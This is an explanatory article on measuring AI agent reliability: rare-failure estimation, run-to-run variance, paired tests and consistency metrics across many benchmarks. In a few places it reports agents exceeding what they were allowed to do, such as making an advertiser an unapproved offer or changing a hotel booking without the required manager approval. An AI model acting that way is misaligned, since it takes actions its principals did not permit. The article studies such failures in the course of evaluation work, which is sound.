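*SCARCE* (2026) adapts subset simulation, a method that structural engineers use to estimate rare failures, to language models. Like the milestone method, it reaches the rare event through a series of more likely ones. Such methods usually need a measure of how close a run came to failing, which may not exist for all-or-nothing failures such as deleting a database.

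*Importance sampling* makes the failure happen more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this. If an altered model fails 1,000 times as often as the original, each failure counts for one thousandth. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) produces the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. For events such as the appearance of particular words, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even with training included. After training, it needed only 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, and 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

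That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not 1 per cent from 2 per cent. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a training signal that indicates progress towards the failure. Yang and colleagues tested it with fixed prompts on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how well it would work for a large agent using tools.

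Deliberate attacks can also provide more evidence per trial than ordinary prompts. Kaur imagines a team that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful result to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The team must first measure its success rate on models known to be safe or unsafe. The result also doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

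Ordinary programs can be tested with even fewer runs, because software can sometimes prove that a whole range of inputs is safe. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) combined such proofs with random tests of the remaining inputs, and needed up to 100 times fewer runs than with random testing alone. Their method requires a deterministic program and a known distribution of inputs, so it doesn't apply to a conversation with a customer. It could apply to the airline's cancellation tool if the airline built the insurance rule into the tool instead of relying on the agent to follow it.

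## Experiments on how much results change between identical runs

To plan a test with the formulas above, an evaluator needs to know how much an agent's score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. In the largest experiment on this, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

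### Sixty thousand trials on one benchmark

The researchers used three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one that the researchers wrote (nano-agent) and the one in which DeepSWE-preview was trained (R2E-Gym). Each pairing ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, for a total of 12 configurations and 60,000 trials. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved in a run, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

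| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

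The best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 points apart in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 points apart in the least steady. That range would widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a measured value of 1.5 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.7.

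DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a first try. Given five tries, it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once (the best case) but only 15.5 per cent every time (the worst case). The gap of 37.4 points consists of tasks on which some tries would succeed and others fail. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case, but according to the detailed results, that figure is the largest gain from one try to five.

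Anyone can download these three models, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Scores on the same benchmark would vary less with a stronger agent, because fewer tasks would succeed in some runs and fail in others. At the 97 per cent that Vals AI listed for Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation could hardly exceed 0.8 points. But on harder work, even leading agents are inconsistent. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office tasks among simulated colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attempted 94 of the tasks three times each, and solved 84.0 per cent at least once but only 50.0 per cent every time. On 32 tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and on 16 of those a failed run did something the task prohibited. In one case, the agent did the job properly in one run and made an advertiser an unapproved offer in others.

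### How identical runs come apart

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, so a single different token changes the probabilities for everything after it. In an agent, this can lead to a different tool call, and the model then uses the result of that call in its next step.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task usually diverge within the first 1 per cent of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at the recommended temperature, the median position of the first difference was the fifth token.

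In one example, the task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Django paginator. Two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent then searched a single file, and the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second looked at more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

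The example shows how a difference can grow, but the choice of verb may not have decided the outcome. Pairs of successful runs also diverge early, and the first agent could still have put its code in the right place. Finding the decisive step would require restarting the agent many times from successive points in each transcript and seeing where its success rate changes.

The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more because differences have more steps in which to grow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, provides some support. One model scored 0.000 and 0.679 in different runs of the same task, and results varied most on tasks that involved several applications. Every run started from the same state, so leftovers from earlier runs did not cause the variation, although response times may have differed. The benchmark's designers chose these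 cases because they were striking, so the cases do not show how large the variation usually is.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

The same input often produces different text even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token. This is partly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

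A graphics processor computes long sums in parts, and how it splits them can depend on the hardware and on the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes at the same time. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a probability. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable, and the runs then diverge as they would at any other temperature. Tools can also behave differently between runs. For example, a set of tests may finish just inside a time limit in one run and just outside it in the next, so the agent reads a different result.

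In the Stockholm experiment, temperature 0 delayed the first difference between runs but didn't prevent it. The median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. The standard deviation of the scores was not lower at temperature 0 in any of the six pairings, and it was higher in four, though with ten runs each the increases may be due to chance.

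Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' scores changed by less than two points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. That is plausible, although the scores alone don't show how. The drop supports Miller's warning that lowering the temperature to reduce noise can change the average score.

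### Variation from outside the model

Mustahsan and colleagues list other parts of an evaluation that can change a result. Instructions may be ambiguous, services may respond slowly or reject requests, testing software has different rules for retries and timeouts, and graders may rely on approximate matching. Some of these vary from run to run, but others stay fixed within one evaluation and differ between evaluators. Repeating the runs can't reveal the effect of the fixed ones. For example, a machine with too little memory will affect all ten runs.

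**Computing resources.** Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began after the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any trial that exceeded the recommendation even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed temporary excesses.

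The engineers then ran the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings, from strict limits to none. Between the two extremes, the share of trials lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 per cent, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1 per cent but barely changed the success rate, because most of the trials that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task on fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit, so a generous limit makes the task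 easier mainly for the first group.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but did not measure this effect. It probably occurs because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Across seven customer models, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent overall, and from 64 to 92 per cent on the airline tasks. Each customer model went through each task only once, so some of the spread is run-to-run variation, but chance alone is unlikely to produce the 15.2-point range in overall scores. Without one customer model, GPT-5.4-mini, that range falls to 7.6 points,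 and chance could account for much of that.

Simulated customers who strayed from their goal lowered the agent's pass rate the most, by about 51 points on average. The most common error was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the pass rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so the test was slightly easier.

**Websites.** A live website can change between two runs. When Zhu and colleagues audited OSWorld's Chrome tasks, such changes had broken more than a quarter of them. Even a private copy of a site can load slowly or return an error. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which deliberately added network faults sharply reduced success. In their own tests of web agents, they reran trials when they identified a network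 or browser fault, so their results include less of this variation than an unattended test would.

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference in the Stockholm experiment. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of tasks in nano-agent but 34.9 per cent in R2E-Gym. Neither scaffold was better for every model, since Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 percentage points higher in R2E-Gym. Nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per trial and R2E-Gym allowed 100, which may explain part of the gap.

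*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of configuration choices with the effect of running the same agent again. The agents had to find and operate a specialised scientific model, such as one that works with images of galaxies. For each of four tasks, the researchers ran 432 configurations five times each. The configurations differed in the model's size, the time limit, the information supplied and the instructions about reasoning and checking.

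In 42 per cent of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some of the five runs but not in others. On the three tasks where the specialised model was better than the agent's own, and counting only serious attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1 per cent of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9 per cent. When scores are averaged over five runs, the share due to configurations rises to about 81 per cent, and Wiedmann and colleagues consider five runs enough on average to tell configurations apart. These figures may not carry over to other work, because the agents had between 5 and 20 minutes and one slow step could keep them from finishing.

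### A steady average over unsteady tasks

The average score can stay almost the same while the results on individual tasks change. Hajimiri and colleagues ran a plain web agent built on GPT-5.4-mini three times on 187 tasks in a simulated online shop. It solved 70, 73 and 73 of them, an average of 38.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. These similar totals don't show whether the agent solved the same tasks each time.

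The agent solved 87 tasks at least once but only 52 in all three runs. Its result changed on the other 35, nearly one in five of all tasks, even though the temperature was 0. The totals imply that it solved 25 of these tasks twice and 10 once. Between runs, gains on some tasks nearly cancelled losses on others. In each run with 73 successes, 21 were on tasks that the agent failed in another run, so a shop that used one run to decide which requests the agent could handle would have been wrong about many of them.

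The small standard deviation was also partly luck, because three totals are too few to measure it well. Wang recommends calculating run-to-run variation from the results on each task instead. For this agent, the 35 mixed tasks give an estimated standard deviation of about 1.8 points, twice the estimate from the three totals.

In *ComponentBench* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 mini scored 52.5 per cent in both of two runs on 278 computer-use tasks. But it passed 24 tasks only in the first run and another 24 only in the second, so the result changed on 17.3 per cent of the tasks.

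### Testing a claimed improvement of two points

Suppose a developer reports that a new version of a coding agent solved 36.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, up from 34.4 per cent for the old version, in one run each. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would then differ by at least two points about 35 per cent of the time.

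Larger leads can also disappear. On 106 tasks from a simulated discussion site, the plain GPT-5.4-mini agent scored 38.7, 35.8 and 29.2 per cent in three runs, and a version that learned reusable skills scored 26.4, 30.2 and 30.2. The plain agent was 12 points ahead in the first run and one point behind in the third. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a lead of 0.054, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two configurations tested on five tasks. The lead came entirely from one task. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035.

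Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent it takes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a standard deviation *σ* between runs and an improvement *d*, the number is

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*d*)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For two points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the answer is nine runs per agent, or 9,000 trials in all. Because of the square, an improvement of one point takes 36 runs per agent, while five points takes only two. The answer also depends heavily on how steady the agent is. Two points would take two runs at the lowest standard deviation they measured and 13 at the highest. The smallest of these numbers are optimistic, since they assume that the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, which one or two runs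 cannot establish.

Nine runs are enough only if both agents attempt the same 500 tasks and the evaluator compares them task by task, so that the difficulty common to both agents cancels out. If the improvement is the same on every task, the figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym imply that nine runs of each agent give a standard error of 0.7 points for the difference between their scores.

If the evaluator instead treated the two scores as coming from different sets of tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points, because it would have to account for the possibility that one set was easier. More runs could never bring it below 2.1, so 500 tasks would be too few to detect a two-point improvement reliably. The calculation that gave nine runs already relies on pairing, so pairing does not reduce that number further.

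In an example from SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models that started from the same point and then received different training. When he treated their scores as unrelated, he found no meaningful difference. A paired comparison with one attempt per task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. When he also averaged results from five successive stages of training, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

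Many published results include only one run per agent. A paired test comparing two agents then uses only the tasks that one passes and the other fails, because the remaining tasks give no reason to prefer either agent. If the agents are equally good, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements would all favour the same agent 6.3 per cent of the time, and six would do so 3.1 per cent of the time, so a significant result requires at least six disagreements. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) notes that on a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks, this means a lead of at least 12.5 percentage points. On 33 tasks from AssistantBench, it means a lead of at least 18.2 points, which is more than the 15.2-point gap between the best and worst results.

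These are minimum leads, because each agent usually solves some tasks that the other fails. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares scaffolds, calculates that single runs on 447 tasks have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points, or 3.7 points for a model whose runs disagree less often. A two-point improvement is too small to detect reliably in either case. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied the paired test to the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference between any two neighbouring entries. These entries may still differ in ability, but one run of each is not enough to rank them.

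Repeating a test averages out only the variation that differs from run to run. If all nine runs of the old agent took place on a busy weekday and all nine of the new one on a quiet Sunday, the new agent's average would still include any advantage from faster responses. Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several days and times of day. An evaluator can also alternate the two agents so that both run under the same conditions. Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard lead below three points until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

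## Experiments on whether newer agents succeed more consistently

Repeated trials can also show whether agents are becoming more dependable. The comparison usually starts with the June 2024 results that Yao and colleagues published with *τ-bench*. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, completed an average of about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25 per cent.

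Agents now do much better on this kind of work. In March 2026 the top agent on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's leaderboard for the 26 airline tasks without known faults, had an accuracy of 83.1 per cent. Judging by its consistency score, described in the next part, it passed at least 17 of the 26 tasks in all five of its runs. GPT-4o's 35 per cent came from all 50 tasks, including the faulty ones, so the cleaner test explains some of the difference.

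Newer benchmarks of the same type have adopted repeated runs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 tasks in business software. In the first round, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished ahead of Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks, so the researchers ran two more rounds to see whether the order would hold.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, examined how consistency changed across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from mid-2026. Each model attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps.

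The agents ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. To vary the conditions, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and had a language model search the transcripts for broken rules.

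From these runs they calculated twelve measures, which they group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The most important one for repeated trials is *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its result never changes. Suppose an agent passes one task five times, a second task four times and a third task never. Its outcome consistency is (1 + 0.36 + 1)/3, or 0.79.

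An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in this calculation, which Rabanser and colleagues later corrected. The leaderboard figures from March 2026 appear to predate the correction. All 13 are multiples of 1/26, as they would be if each task scored 1 when all five results agreed and 0 otherwise. If so, the best agent's score of 0.77 means that it got the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks. At most 24 of its 108 successes in 130 trials can have come from the other six tasks, so it must have passed at least 17 tasks every time.

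### Findings by dimension

Consistency remained low in all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, making costs hard to predict.

**Robustness** is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded. For example, an agent could recover from a server error but fail when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

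**Predictability** concerns the agent's stated confidence. Calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the agent's actual success rate, has improved, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and always says it is 80 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check.

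**Safety** improved in that recent models broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on *τ-bench* over the 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Each benchmark was also run with only one scaffold, and another might have given different results.

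### Ninety software failures and two models

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about stronger models. They gave agents the records of 90 breakdowns of large online services, each with a known cause, and asked which component was responsible. They counted a trial as a success if the agent's first answer was correct. They ran GPT-6 Luna, a small model, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on each case in two scaffolds.

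| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (%) | 68.5 to 68.9 | 84.1 to 87.0 |
| Cases solved in some runs but not all (%) | 32 to 36 | 7 to 8 |

The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol than with Luna. Luna could therefore solve most of the cases Sol could, but often failed to solve the same case a second or third time. With Codex as the scaffold, Luna's three runs scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent, while Sol's all scored between 86.7 and 87.8. Letting either model reason for longer added only 2 to 4 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model "mainly improves reliability".

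### Why the studies disagree

The formula alone does not explain the disagreement, because Princeton's measure, outcome consistency, would also have shown a large improvement. With three runs, a case that an agent solves once or twice has an outcome consistency of 1/9, and any other case has 1. If *U* is the share of cases solved once or twice, the average is 1 − 8*U*/9, which is 0.68 to 0.72 for Luna and 0.93 to 0.94 for Sol.

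But outcome consistency can fall when an agent gets better. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64. If its success rate rises to 50 per cent, its consistency drops to zero, and at 90 per cent it returns to 0.64. Luna's success rate was already above 50 per cent, where improvement usually makes results more consistent. A weaker agent may start below 50 per cent, where going from never solving a task to solving it occasionally makes it less consistent.

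On Princeton's leaderboard, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 32.1 per cent, had the second-highest consistency of the 13, with the same result in every run on 18 of the 26 tasks. It cannot have passed more than eight tasks every time, so it failed at least ten of the 18 every time. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that an agent is dependable. Consistent failure probably also explains part of why smaller models did well. pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure, but it mixes consistency with ability.

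The choice of tasks also matters, since the Princeton study found more improvement on *τ-bench* than on GAIA. A software failure has one correct diagnosis, with the evidence for it in the records, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong. The studies also tested different models. None of Princeton's 15 models belongs to the GPT-6 generation, and Bi and colleagues compared a small model with a stronger one, not an old model with its successor. A comparison of two models on one kind of work cannot establish a general trend.

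Finally, the number of runs affects the score. An agent with a true 50 per cent chance of success on every task should have an outcome consistency of zero, but chance agreement between runs raises its expected score to 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### ThinkingBox: 507 workflows, 20 times each

A much larger test from late 2026 helps to separate these explanations. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, and a benchmark of 507 business tasks. The tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in *τ-bench*, each task has a simulated customer or employee, a written policy, and a grader that compares the final database with the one correct state.

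Every agent attempted each task 20 times. In 30 tasks, a model also checks the agent's closing message. In the other 477, an agent can pass by making the right changes, even if it describes them wrongly. Real work could be harder, because the designers left out tasks with several defensible outcomes and the simulated users always cooperate.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success, 66.5 per cent, and passed 47.5 per cent of the tasks in all 20 trials. Kimi-K3, the best model with downloadable weights, excluding models the researchers trained, averaged 57.4 per cent but passed only 17.6 per cent of the tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 therefore led Kimi-K3 by about 9 points in average success and about 30 points in tasks passed every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once but 10.9 per cent every time.

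The newest model did not always have the best average. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3 per cent of trials, compared with 65.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. But GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, as one can calculate from the standard errors that Li and colleagues publish. If *a* is the average success rate and *V* the variance of the success rates on individual tasks, then

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (*a*(1 − *a*) − *V*)

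*V* equals the number of tasks times the square of the standard error. GPT-6 Astra's standard error is 2.03 points, so *V* is 507 × 0.0203², or 0.209. Since *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.243, the model's outcome consistency is 0.86. The same calculation for five other models gives the following results.

| Model | Average success (%) | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 0.63 |
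| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7 | 0.89 |

GPT-6 Astra passed most tasks either nearly always or nearly never, while GPT-5.4's results changed much more from trial to trial. This supports the view that newer models can be more consistent even when they do not succeed more often. Mistral-Large-3 was the most consistent because it almost always failed, which supports the suspicion about Princeton's smaller models. Both effects appear in the same benchmark, with the same grader and number of trials.

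Developers can also train an agent to be more consistent. *ThinkingBox*, a post on a Microsoft site (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026), describes a traveller who wants to move from a hotel suite to a cheaper room, which needs a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 trials. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking alone in all 20. The number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, while Li and colleagues report that average success rose by only 9 points. The starting figure is uncertain, because 38 tasks are 7.5 per cent of the benchmark, but the paper gives 10.9 per cent, or about 55 tasks. Even from 55, the number would have nearly doubled.

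### ShellBench: everyday requests

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a restaurant. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The agent typically has to search through nearly 200 files, some outdated or contradictory. It passes a task only if it meets every criterion, including safety criteria such as keeping private details out of a message.

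The first version, in November, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts, with five scaffolds, three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each combination. Overall, 42.9 per cent of attempts passed. At least one attempt passed in 59.9 per cent of the groups of three, and all three passed in 26.5 per cent.

If one attempt passed, the chance that the other two also passed is the share of groups in which all three passed, divided by the average success rate.

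| Model | Average success (%) | All three passed (%) | Other two passed, given one pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 78 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 76 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8 | 46.7 | 79 |
| Hy4 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 19.4 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 | 45 |

A success from one of the leading models was therefore much more likely to be repeatable than a success from a weak one. Still, about one in five of the leaders' successes came from a group in which another attempt failed. With both models at their highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra by either measure, although its average of 66.4 per cent was the highest of any model.

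Models of middling ability have the most tasks that they can solve only sometimes, as Princeton's formula would suggest. The share of groups with mixed results was 26 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The published averages imply a share of at least 32 per cent for Hy4, in the middle of the ranking, and at most 31 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, at the bottom.

The scaffold also affects consistency. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts in 54.7 per cent of groups in Codex and 37.7 per cent in Claude Code, a difference of 17 points. Its average success differed less, by 9.3 points, with 64.7 per cent in Codex and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code.

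These failure rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. One task asks the agent for a single restaurant that suits everyone and the names of the files that settled the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, which would have satisfied a user who only wanted a place to eat. But only 220 attempts passed, and another 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the required files.

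GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, grades 90 of the 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of its verdicts on single criteria, and these reviewers confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Nobody checked its verdicts on whole tasks. A typical task has seven or eight criteria, and an agent must meet all of them in all three attempts to count as consistent. Even occasional grading errors could therefore noticeably lower the share of groups in which all three attempts pass.

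### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests consistency on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The model answers in one step without tools, so this is not a test of agents, but it does show how much the model itself varies without a scaffold, simulated customer or changing environment.

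The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The main score estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, with an average accuracy of 97.8 per cent and a 16-answer score of 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 91.2 per cent, but its 16-answer score was 63.0 per cent.

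Kelly and colleagues define the reliability gap as the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 minus the 16-answer score. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. The gap overstates how much the models vary, because a single correct answer to any of the four questions counts as being able to solve the whole family. A model that always answers three of the questions correctly and always fails the fourth would have a gap of 100 points on that family without varying.

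Repeated answers to the same question give a better measure of variation. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9 per cent chance of answering correctly at least once in four attempts and a 97.5 per cent chance of answering correctly all four times. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and 24.5 for GPT-6 Luna. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are therefore on questions that it gets wrong every time.

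The questions are also harder for models than everyday easy questions would be, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. People answered only 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had already dropped any that fewer than three of four people solved. A person with a 90.8 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and whose errors were independent, would get 16 out of 16 right only 21 per cent of the time.

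More reasoning helped here much more than in the software-failure study. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 16-answer score rose from 35.3 per cent at its lowest effort to 67.6 per cent at its highest. But the benefit depends on the kind of question. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the higher effort added 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3.1 on questions about what a picture shows.

### Does enough ability make consistency redundant?

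An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so measuring consistency separately adds little when an agent's success rate is close to 100 per cent. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². At an average of 98 per cent, the minimum is 0.92, so consistency can vary little. The minimum falls to 0.36 at 80 per cent and 0.04 at 60 per cent, which leaves much more room for consistency to vary.

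Rabanser and colleagues accept the point for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic work, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. The ThinkingBox results support them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average success but very different consistency, so no one could tell from the averages alone which was more likely to repeat a success.

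The objection does apply to predictability, a part of Princeton's overall score that depends on accuracy more than the researchers intended. They measure it by the *Brier score*, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. On the airline leaderboard, an agent with an accuracy of 50.0 per cent had a predictability of 0.51, and one with 83.1 per cent had 0.87. An overconfident agent can therefore raise its reliability score by succeeding more often, without getting better at recognising its own failures.

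## Planning and reporting an evaluation with repeated trials

Anyone testing an agent has to decide which tasks to use, how many times to run each one and when to stop. Most of the advice on these choices comes from people who build such tests. It is based on their experience and is less well tested than the experimental results above, because they rarely compare teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

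### Collecting and checking tasks

In their January 2026 guide, engineers at Anthropic suggest starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which a company can find in its bug reports and support queue. They have seen teams put off testing in the belief that it requires hundreds of tasks. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A rise from 8 to 16 successes in 20 tasks is unlikely to be luck, whereas a rise from 15 to 16 could easily be.

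The same set is a poor measure of the failure rate in ordinary work. Its tasks were included because an agent once failed them, so they are probably harder than typical requests. Even if an agent passed 50 out of 50, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8 per cent.

Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each task, and Anthropic adds that they should be able to pass it themselves. Everything the grader checks should be clear from the instruction. An audit of Terminal-Bench showed that a good script can fail if the task doesn't say where to save it and the tests check only one location. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for each task.

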